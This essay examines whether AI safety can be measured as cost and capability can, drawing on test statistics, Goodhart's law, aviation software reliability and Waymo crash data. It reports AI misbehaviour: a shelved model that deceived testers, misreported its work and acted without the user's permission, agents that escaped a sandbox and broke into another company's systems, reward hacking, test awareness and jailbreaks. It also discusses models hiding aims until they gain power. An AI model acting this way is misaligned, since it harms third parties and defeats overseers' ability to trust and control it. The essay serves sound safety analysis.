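# Whether AI safety can be measured, and whether commercial incentives crowd out the safety work that cannot

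## The argument and the terms it uses

AI safety is the degree to which an AI system avoids causing harm, to its users or to anyone else. Capability is what the system can do, and developers usually report it as scores on tasks. The companies that train general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, divide their computing power, staff and time between the two. Critics often argue that market pressure is bound to make these companies neglect safety, whatever they say in public, because they can measure cost and capability but mostly not safety. As a precedent, they usually cite social media companies, which they say called safety a priority and acted otherwise.

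A decision that OpenAI took in September 2026 shows what such a company can and cannot count. OpenAI had planned to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and on 28 September news broke that it had dropped the release. The model showed more deception in tests than its predecessor, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. At times it failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. It had also improved in one respect, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* noted: it gave up less often when a task became hard. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, whom Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*,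 quotes. (Alignment is the work of making a system behave as people intend.)

Much of what a company gives up in such a trade-off has a price. Training cost, meaning the money, computing power and time that go into a model, runs to hundreds of millions of dollars for the most advanced systems. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing to train and run models in 2025, out of a company-wide operating expense of $12.65 billion. These figures come from its prospectus, the document it prepared for investors before selling shares to the public, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

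The cost of delaying a new model by a month is harder to estimate, though ordinary forecasting can approximate it. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports, or about $5.65 billion a month. Older models keep selling during the delay, so it costs only part of that. Error cost is what a model's mistakes cost the company or its customers in refunds, rework, lost sales or fines, and much of it eventually appears in the accounts.

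There is no agreed figure for how much harm another month of testing would prevent. Engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. When developers budget for safety work, they can therefore measure the time and computing it takes but not the harm it prevents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in one kind of training and puts the overhead of monitoring the company's models at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. Anthropic said that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in a sample week in July. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni,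 2026) reports that the company told investors the returns on its safety spending were unclear.

### How a developer decides on a release

A developer first trains a model on large amounts of data, then refines it, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks. Staff test it throughout and often use it inside the company before public launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* calls for sealed-off computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after launch. OpenAI also requires "safety cases", structured arguments with evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting, and concedes that its requirements slow releases, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported.

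People make the final decision. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate.

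Competition puts the most direct pressure on that judgement. A company that delays a launch for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, as well as first-mover advantage, the lasting gain in market share from releasing a product before rivals do. OpenAI allows for this pressure in its framework, where it writes that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

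Investors and customers add to the pressure. Anthropic had committed about $895.4 billion by the end of September 2026, nearly all of it to computing and infrastructure, Financial Express reports. Many of those costs are fixed, while revenue rises and falls with use. Two customers without long-term contracts supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, and the company told investors that new models drive usage. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the company's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models did worse than rivals' in practical use. If that is right, a weak or late model affects revenue within months. Governments also add pressure, and American officials regard a lead over China as paramount, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*.

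### Three claims

The critics' argument is easier to assess as three separate claims:

1. Safety is harder to measure than cost or capability.
2. Competition shifts companies' effort towards what they measure.
3. Companies' conduct therefore departs from what they say about safety.

Each of these claims can be true without the others, but people who make the argument tend to treat them as one claim, and often take evidence for one as evidence for all.

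The difficulty of measuring safety does not by itself show how much effort a developer will put into it. A developer with no rivals and patient owners might find safety just as hard to measure as other developers do and still spend heavily on it, because its managers believe in the work or fear a scandal.

The second claim describes crowding out, in which effort on one task falls because the reward for another has risen. Formal models of races between companies are one account of how this happens. But the claim is only that effort follows measurement. If someone devised a good safety score and buyers cared about it, the same competition would increase effort on safety. Someone who accepts the second claim but rejects the first therefore has grounds for optimism.

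A company's conduct can differ from its statements for reasons unrelated to measurement or markets, such as ambition, carelessness or government orders. Its conduct can also match its statements while safety suffers. For example, OpenAI has said it might relax its requirements after a rival's release, so relaxing them then would be consistent with what it said. The "therefore" in the third claim needs its own evidence, since a broken promise does not show why the company broke it.

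### Three kinds of harm

The strength of each claim depends on the harm. Many errors are frequent and visible to customers, such as code that fails, a wrong figure in a report, or an agent that says it has finished a task it skipped. GPT-6.1 Astra's unreliable accounts of its own work partly belong in this category. A developer can count complaints or run an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares the results. The company loses revenue when these errors drive customers away, so competition may well favour safety. Counting complaints misses errors that nobody notices, such as bad advice that a user follows without tracing the consequences back to the model.

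Harm to third parties is different because the people who suffer it are neither buyers nor sellers. Economists call such a cost an externality. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet during tests got out and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Bengio and colleagues give the example of people depicted in AI-generated intimate images without their consent. Victims can sometimes measure their losses, but the developer doesn't bear them unless a court, a regulator or a contract requires it to. Liability for AI harms remains unclear, partly because responsibility is spread across those who develop a model, build on it, deploy it and use it. Better measurement would help, but it would not by itself make the developer pay.

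Then there are rare catastrophes. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's 2026 rules for complying with European and Californian law define systemic risk as a foreseeable chance that a model causes more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's older framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at more than 10%. President Trump said that same month that people were "bringing up things that won't happen", and there is no record of past cases that could settle the disagreement.

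Market prices are little help in estimating the likelihood of the worst outcomes. thezvi says that if Anthropic's technology kills everyone, its shares and bonds will perform identically, so comparing their prices can't show how likely that is. A company's liability is also limited to what it owns, and the damage from a large enough disaster would exceed that. The first claim is strongest for catastrophes and weakest for errors that customers notice.

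### Success as an absence of events

The deeper difficulty with measuring safety is that success means harm does not happen. A new capability has visible results, such as a solved problem or a finished program, but the benefit of a safeguard is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody observes the latter. By shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI removed the best evidence on whether shelving it was worthwhile, because nobody will see what the model would have done with millions of users.

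A clean record still limits how high the rate of harm could plausibly be. Suppose a model causes a certain harm with probability *p* on each use, independently of other uses. The chance of *n* uses in a row without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so *n* clean trials rule out higher rates at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 harmful results a day at ten million daily uses. To rule out a rate above one in a billion, a developer would need about three billion clean trials.

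Such numbers are manageable for common errors but unattainable for an event that might occur once in a decade across the whole industry. A careful company and a careless but lucky one will therefore have the same record for years.

The calculation also assumes that tests resemble real use. Models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, which researchers call test awareness, and may behave differently when they do. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic warned investors that this is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". If a model recognises tests, three thousand tests without a failure may be very weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

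### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Developers cannot count disasters that did not happen, so they use a proxy, which is something measured in place of what they care about. One common proxy for prevented harm is the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. Developers often measure this share with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures, and a proxy can lack construct validity from the start.

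A measure can also be useful at first and later become unreliable. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once authorities rely on them for control. The popular version, now called Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Refusals show how this happens. Among models that haven't been trained to score well on a refusal test, those that refuse more dangerous requests may well be safer, because careful training produces both results. But if a developer rewards the refusal score itself, the easiest way to raise it may be to have the model refuse any request that contains certain words. The score would rise, but the model would refuse a student's harmless chemistry question and still answer a dangerous request that had been reworded. Bengio and colleagues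 note that researchers have bypassed safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. A similar problem arises during training, where OpenAI describes "reward hacking", in which a model finds ways to earn high rewards without achieving the intended outcome.

Capability scores are also proxies. In multiple-choice tests, models can reach right answers by shortcuts, which inflates their results. The first claim is therefore about a difference of degree, which depends largely on how soon people discover that a score is wrong. A customer who buys a model because of an inflated coding score can find out within weeks, while an inflated score for preventing catastrophes may stand for years because nothing has happened to contradict it. Goodhart's law also complicates the hopeful reading of the second claim, because competition over a safety score could raise the score faster than it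 improves safety.

### Stated and revealed priorities

The third claim compares a company's stated priority, which is what it says it puts first, with its revealed priority, which is what its choices show it puts first when two aims conflict. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, for example, gives a stated priority when it names human control over the future as part of the company's core belief. Money spent on safety when nothing else is at stake reveals little about priorities, so the useful cases are those in which a company has to give up something it wants for the sake of safety.

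Even a company's actions are hard to interpret. In September 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay calling for slower frontier AI development. thezvi interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that most of this slowing must happen across the industry or not at all. A company with that view can keep pace with its competitors while calling for a common limit, without contradicting itself.

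Conduct that looks cautious can also be interpreted in more than one way. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and that OpenAI said a pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and some sceptics quoted by the Hindustan Times thought they had financial reasons for waiting to do so. One decision is seldom enough to distinguish concern for safety from concern for reputation, so a series of decisions, some of them expensive, is better evidence.

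Research on social media uses nearly the same words for a different question. It compares the stated and revealed preferences of users, who may, for example, tell a survey that they want less outrage in their feeds and then click on it. Researchers dispute whether engagement (how much people use a product, measured in visits, time, clicks or comments) is a fair guide to what is good for them. A company could be honest about its priorities but wrong about what its users want. It could also mislead the public about its safety work, a matter on which courts have made findings about Meta, even if users want exactly what they click on.

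## The case that AI safety cannot be measured as cost and capability can

People who hold this view accept that developers can score models on safety tests, but deny that a good score is strong evidence about the harms they fear most. Some of their reasons concern AI systems that can recognise when they are being tested. Others apply to any complicated software, and engineers had worked them out for aircraft software by the early 1990s.

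### Systems that may only look safe

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk whose wife is president of Anthropic, compares testing AI with testing cars. Crash tests show car makers roughly what would happen in a real crash, and test drives in light traffic will probably reveal a steering fault. If the makers miss a problem, the worst result tends to be a handful of accidents and a recall. Karnofsky thinks most AI capability research works like this, as does some safety research, since it is fairly easy to test whether a model uses toxic language. But he worries about systems that develop aims their makers did not intend and deceive people to achieve them, and he gives four reasons why good test results could then mislead.

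The Lance Armstrong problem is named after the cyclist who won seven Tours de France and seemed unusually clean while testers caught many of his competitors. More than five years after his last win, an investigation concluded that he had used drugs during his career. Suppose developers ask a model to make a website faster and catch it falsifying the loading time. They change the training and then catch fewer such incidents. The model may have become more honest, but the count would also fall if it had become better at deceiving them, or better at judging when they would catch it, so that it now deceives only when they won't.

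King Lear judged his daughters by how they treated him while he still held the throne. AI developers likewise judge models while they still decide which to release, modify or shut down. A model with ambitious aims of its own would have reason to behave well during that time, but could act against people once it had a real chance to disempower them. The only direct way to test how a model behaves with that much power is to give it the power, and by then it would be too late to fix a bad result.

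Karnofsky's other two problems concern systems that did not exist when he wrote. The lab mice problem is that researchers were studying models too weak to show the behaviour that mattered, like doctors who could experiment only on mice. He was not certain that such a model could learn to deceive its supervisors even if somebody trained it to. The first contact problem is about AI far beyond human ability. Such systems might coordinate so well that people could not use one to supervise another, or rearrange their own internals to mislead anyone who examined them. There is no earlier case to help estimate how likely that is.

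Recent models do deceive in tests, and GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, did so more than its predecessor. Researchers can now study deception in working systems, so the lab mice problem has shrunk, as Karnofsky expected. The same change has made the Lance Armstrong problem worse. An honest-looking record was decent evidence of honesty when models could barely deceive anyone, but it is weaker evidence now. The King Lear problem depends on a model's ability to tell a test from a real situation, the ability Anthropic warned its investors about. No one yet knows how models would behave with lasting power over people, and the first contact problem is unchanged.

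The most direct reply, which Karnofsky himself emphasises, is that testers need not rely on ordinary behaviour alone. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings (mechanistic interpretability). They can also put extra effort into auditing a random sample of its answers. If such audits were common in real use, a model that deceived only when it expected to get away with it would have few chances to do so. This is a good reply to the Lance Armstrong problem, and it makes the measurement incomplete rather than impossible.

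Testing is of limited use against the King Lear problem, which is that a model's behaviour under human control may not show how it would behave with power. Developers can simulate a chance to seize power and penalise a model for taking it, but the result is informative only if the model mistakes the simulation for a real chance. Nobody can measure in advance what a model would do with its first real chance, so developers have to infer it from other evidence. Systems far beyond human ability do not exist yet, so neither their safety nor their capabilities can be measured.

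### What a clean record proves

Even if a model has no hidden aims and cannot recognise tests, but is merely unreliable, its rare failures are hard to measure because it takes many tests to show that a failure rate is low. After *n* tests with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate *p*, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

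After 10,000 tests without a failure, a model's failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. If people use the model 100 million times a day in similar ways, it could fail up to 30,000 times a day. The true rate may be zero, but the developer cannot tell from these tests whether the model is perfect or fails thousands of times a day. To lower the upper limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure.

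A clean test record can also be weak evidence about how often a model fails. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) shows this for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses would get through all 520 requests without a failure about 59% of the time, compared with about 77% for a model that fails half as often. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should therefore still give the higher rate a probability of about 44% after a clean result.

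The same test is far more informative about common failures. If the failure rate is either one in 100 or one in 200, a test with no failures cuts the odds of the higher rate about fourteenfold. Kaur concludes that safety tests work for frequent harms and that critics who call them worthless are wrong. Rare harms require impractically many trials. If one possible rate is double the other and the higher is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 independent trials without a failure can't halve the odds of the higher rate.

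### Why real tests prove less than the formula allows

The formula assumes that testers draw their cases at random from real use, that the cases are independent, and that the model stays the same. Developers rarely meet any of these conditions.

An unrepresentative sample can mislead even when the system is simple. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures, but 86% if those numbers are swapped. If the test set matches the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, the figure is 90.7%. Testers of a general-purpose model don't know before release how often people will use it for each task, and those frequencies change as people find new uses.

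Test cases also come in families. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them will probably handle the rest. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of a family and ρ the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 10,000 clean tests are then worth about 2,900, and the ceiling rises from 30,000 failures a day to roughly 100,000. (Kaur notes that putting the corrected number into the formula is only an approximation.)

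A single answer to each prompt is weak evidence too, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that a small model failed about 5.5% of the time when asked the same questions repeatedly, even with its randomness setting at zero. Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares a strict definition, which counts only harmful answers, with a medium one that adds other failures to refuse and a broad one that adds gibberish. The failure rate, and therefore the forecast of incidents per day, depends on the definition.

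The formula is least reliable against adversaries. An attacker searches for requests that work rather than picking them at random, then reuses them and may publish them. A wording that would appear once in a billion ordinary requests can make up most of what attackers send the following week. Kaur states mathematically that a clean test result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use unless some assumption links the tests to real use.

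Developers also keep changing their models. Strictly speaking, each update resets *n* to zero unless the developer can show that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, which itself requires measuring safety.

### Getting more out of each test

The rule of three records each test only as a pass or a fail, but better methods get more information from it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, estimates how likely each request is to produce a harmful answer, even when the model usually refuses it. A jailbreak, which is a request written to get around a model's safeguards, may appear to fail but still succeed once in several hundred attempts.

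They then take the ten most dangerous requests in the test set and convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). They use this score because, under the statistics of extreme values, the highest scores should rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They extend the line to forecast how dangerous the worst request will be in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across their tests, forecasts of the single worst request were too low 34% of the time.

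*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes another shortcut, called importance sampling. The researchers alter a model so that it produces harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and correct mathematically for the alteration. They can then estimate how often the original model produces harmful answers with far fewer samples than they would need if they sampled it directly.

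These results seriously challenge the claim that developers can learn nothing about failures they have not yet seen, but they have limits. Jones and colleagues forecast across at most three orders of magnitude, so 10,000 tests would support a forecast for ten million uses, a tenth of one day's traffic in the example above. They also assume that test requests and real requests come from the same source, and their simulated attackers do not adapt to the model's answers. Importance sampling gives the risk for a given request, but developers still need to know which requests people will send.

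Skilled attackers working for the developer can help with that. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of an expert campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold, about as much as they would after 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate near one in 1,000. To find the real percentages, a developer would have to run the same campaign against models it already knows to be dangerous or acceptable. Kaur finds that laboratories often build dangerous reference models but almost never publish the success rates.

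The rule of three therefore shows that it is expensive to measure failures that arise by chance in ordinary use, though the cost is falling. When attackers look for failures, no number of random tests is enough, and the measurement will stay incomplete however much the developer spends.

### A billion hours without a failure

Aviation faced the problem of measuring software safety before AI developers did. Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft has to fail less than once in a billion hours, and in the 1980s and 1990s more and more of that equipment came to depend on software. By the rule of three, a tester would have to run a program for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure to be 95% confident that it met that requirement.

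*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), from NASA's Langley Research Center, examines ways to shorten the testing needed to show that software is extremely reliable. Its example target is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. At that failure rate, ten copies running in parallel would take 114,155 years to produce one expected failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Another approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

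*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached much the same conclusion after considering testing, backup systems, good engineering practice and the record of earlier products. Even combined, these could not show that a program met the strictest reliability requirements. Littlewood and Strigini argued that engineers might build a program that reliable but would not know it until the program had been in use for a very long time. Engineers also could not count on steady improvement, since in some large systems a new fix eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to raise it. This finding is awkward for AI developers, who constantly retrain and update models.

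The most direct reply is that the 1993 papers describe the economics of aircraft. Butler and Finelli assumed that engineers could seldom afford more than ten copies of an expensive system. An AI developer that ran a million copies of a model at once would accumulate a billion hours of operation in about six weeks. Butler and Finelli also conceded that reliability can be measured for software that acts rarely and runs quickly in tests. By their figures, testing a program that receives one input a month would take only 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, later argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

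In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after two decades and agreed that cheap computing had made far longer tests feasible. They still thought their basic message was valid, because even when engineers can run enough tests, they have to trust the simulated environment and whatever decides whether each result is correct.

The second of these is a large obstacle for AI. Flight software can usually be checked against a specification, but judging whether an answer is harmful often takes a person or another model. If an automated judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, a billion tests will produce about 100,000 false alarms, mixed in with any real failures it catches. If the judge misses certain kinds of harm, running more tests won't reveal them.

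Littlewood and Strigini also denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. The 1993 results are therefore best read as showing that testing was prohibitively expensive for the systems studied, not that reliability is unmeasurable in principle.

They also weaken the idea that AI is uniquely hard to measure. The aviation standard of the time set no numerical target for software errors because no method of estimating them was trusted, and regulators relied on good practice instead. British nuclear guidance told designers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate protective systems had to supply the rest of the safety. An AI developer could similarly limit what a model is able to damage, though that means giving up some of what customers pay for.

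### Harm that depends on the user

All the arguments so far rest on the assumption that a model has a failure rate, even if that rate is hard to find. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question that assumption. They argue that whether an output does harm depends on who uses it and where, which is information the model usually lacks.

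Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things". Their clearest example is phishing. A phishing email may only tell somebody that a deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment. The malicious content is in the attachment, which the model isn't given. A model that refused to write any such email would also have to refuse ordinary office correspondence and marketing. Similarly, most of the questions an attacker would ask when developing a biological weapon are about synthetic biology in general. Even a model that never wrote anything false could help a propagandist, who can ask it for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

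If they are right, a single safety score for a model has no fixed meaning, because the same model might be harmless in a school and dangerous in the hands of a criminal group. Kaur reaches a similar position from statistics, arguing that a measured harm rate depends on the test procedure, the scoring rule and the assumed attacker as well as the model, so changing any of those three changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

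Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse, and they allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to ask whether a model will produce them. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, goes further and argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, so a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. The break-in to Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI agents in July 2026 supports Cullen's view. No customer was misusing the agents, and although better containment might have stopped them, how readily a model attempts a break-in depends at least partly on the model.

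The argument also leaves much that can be measured outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor want researchers to estimate marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what people could already do without it. Using that approach, they and their colleagues judged that openly released models add little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws but substantial risk in the creation of intimate images without consent. A developer can also review the hundreds of requests that one account has sent, which is much easier than judging each request alone. Operators of self-driving cars can count crashes on real roads. So the argument shows that tests of a model alone are incomplete, but not that the harm is impossible to measure.

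A developer that finds its model giving dangerous answers can retrain it and avoid bad publicity. If it finds that criminals could use the model's harmless answers in an attack, it has no such fix and would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is therefore in developers' interest not to find out, and recommend that outsiders lead testing for this kind of misuse.

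### Is capability any easier to measure?

The contrast between safety and capability depends on capability being measurable, which Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but that this is weak evidence of whether it can practise law. The exam rewards recall, and the harder parts of a lawyer's work have no single correct answer to score. They think tasks that are easier to score tend to be less like professional work.

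They do think there is one sure way to measure an application's usefulness, which is to build it and test it with professionals in realistic conditions. A similar approach works for many safety failures. A tool made by the health software company Epic to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been relying on diagnoses that doctors had already made. The failure became measurable only after hospitals began using the tool.

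No one can run the equivalent trial for a biological weapon, because it would require people to try to make one. OpenAI instead measured how much information about biological threats people could find, comparing those who had access to a language model with those who had only the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this study was better than earlier ones, which had no such comparison. But an attacker also needs a laboratory and materials, and the study did not test whether a model would help anyone get them.

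## The case that AI safety can be measured

Hospitals found the sepsis tool's faults by using it and counting the cases it missed. Optimists about AI safety think researchers can do the same for any system whose use and resulting harm they can count. On this view, safety is a rate, like infections per operation, and a misleading measure is a reason to build a better one. The best evidence for this view comes from driverless cars, which are AI systems that can kill people and have now driven far enough for researchers to compare them with human drivers.

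### Risk as probability times severity

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation commonly define the risk of an event as its probability multiplied by its severity. If a system can fail in several ways, its total risk is

*p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + *p*₃*s*₃ + …

where each *p* is the chance of one kind of failure per unit of use, such as a flight hour or a mile, and each *s* is the harm that failure does. A fault that costs $100 once in 1,000 uses carries the same risk as a fault that costs $1 million once in ten million uses. Each adds ten cents to the expected cost of a use.

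Aviation regulators set stricter limits for more dangerous failures. Under American guidance for airliners, a failure that makes the crew's job much harder may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, one that could kill a few people once in ten million, and one that could destroy the aircraft once in a billion. The one-in-a-billion target, which software testers could not verify in 1993, is the strictest of these, and the looser targets take much less testing to verify.

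There have been too few nuclear meltdowns to calculate a reliable rate from them. Since the 1970s, engineers have instead estimated the risk by multiplying the frequency of an initial failure by the probabilities of the failures that would have to follow. If a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the main and backup pumps each fail to start one time in 100, the reactor would lose its cooling once in ten million years. Nobody could observe such a rate, but engineers can estimate each number in the calculation from tests and maintenance records. The multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently, and a single event can disable several safety systems, as when the 2011 tsunami flooded most of the backup generators at Fukushima.

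### Waymo's record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. It reports about 271 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Its cars had about three, or 95% fewer.

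Luck could have kept the count as low as three. But if crashes happen independently, a long-run average above about nine would be unlikely to produce so few, and even nine would be roughly 85% below the human figure. Crashes that cause any injury are much more common, so chance matters less, and Waymo had 82% fewer of those. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, an earlier study by company researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, found 85% fewer after only 7.1 million miles. The mileage has since grown 38-fold and the estimate has barely changed, although Waymo refined its methods in the meantime.

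The comparison has to account for differences in how crashes are reported. American regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, while the figures for human drivers come from police records and state estimates of miles driven. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It does not adjust the rate for serious crashes, which if anything favours the human drivers.

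Location matters even more, since human drivers have about 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Waymo therefore weights the human rate by where its own cars drive. It also leaves out freeways and counts crashes regardless of fault. For both its own cars and human drivers, it counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make its cars look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

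Waymo made all these choices itself, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the insurer-funded body known for its crash-test ratings, published one in July 2026. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read hundreds of crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

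Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The gap was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and there was almost no difference in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. Waymo's cars collided with cyclists three times, too few to show whether they were better or worse than human drivers.

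Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The two teams handled unreported crashes differently and covered different periods, so the result is unlikely to come from one team's method. Both studies are weakened by their dependence on the mileage Waymo chooses to publish.

### What a crash count leaves out

Some researchers remain unconvinced. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, quotes Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, who points out that Waymo has mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Both analyses partly correct for this by removing freeways from the human figures. But in the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with about 8% of human drivers' crashes, so the two groups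 were probably driving on rather different streets even within the same city. Waymo's weighting by location should reduce the problem, though it can't adjust for some differences, including the time of day.

Waymo's cars also travel many miles empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt in a crash. About half the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had no occupants. This probably explains some of the fall in injuries, but not most of it, because crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%, and airbags go off whether or not anybody is in the car.

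After a software update, a self-driving car's past record is weaker evidence of its current safety, as is a language model's. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, wants companies to "reset the odometer" after a major update, whereas Waymo pools the records of many versions. Waymo replies that it tests every major update before release, so confidence in the newest version rests partly on those tests. Missy Cummings of George Mason University adds that staff in remote centres sometimes help the cars, so the record reflects the performance of both the cars and the staff.

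Crash counts also omit hazards that don't result in a collision. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* lists cars that parked in bike lanes, passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles. Between April and May 2026, 13 Waymos reportedly drove into closed freeway construction zones, according to AI Incident Database's *Waymo Driver*.

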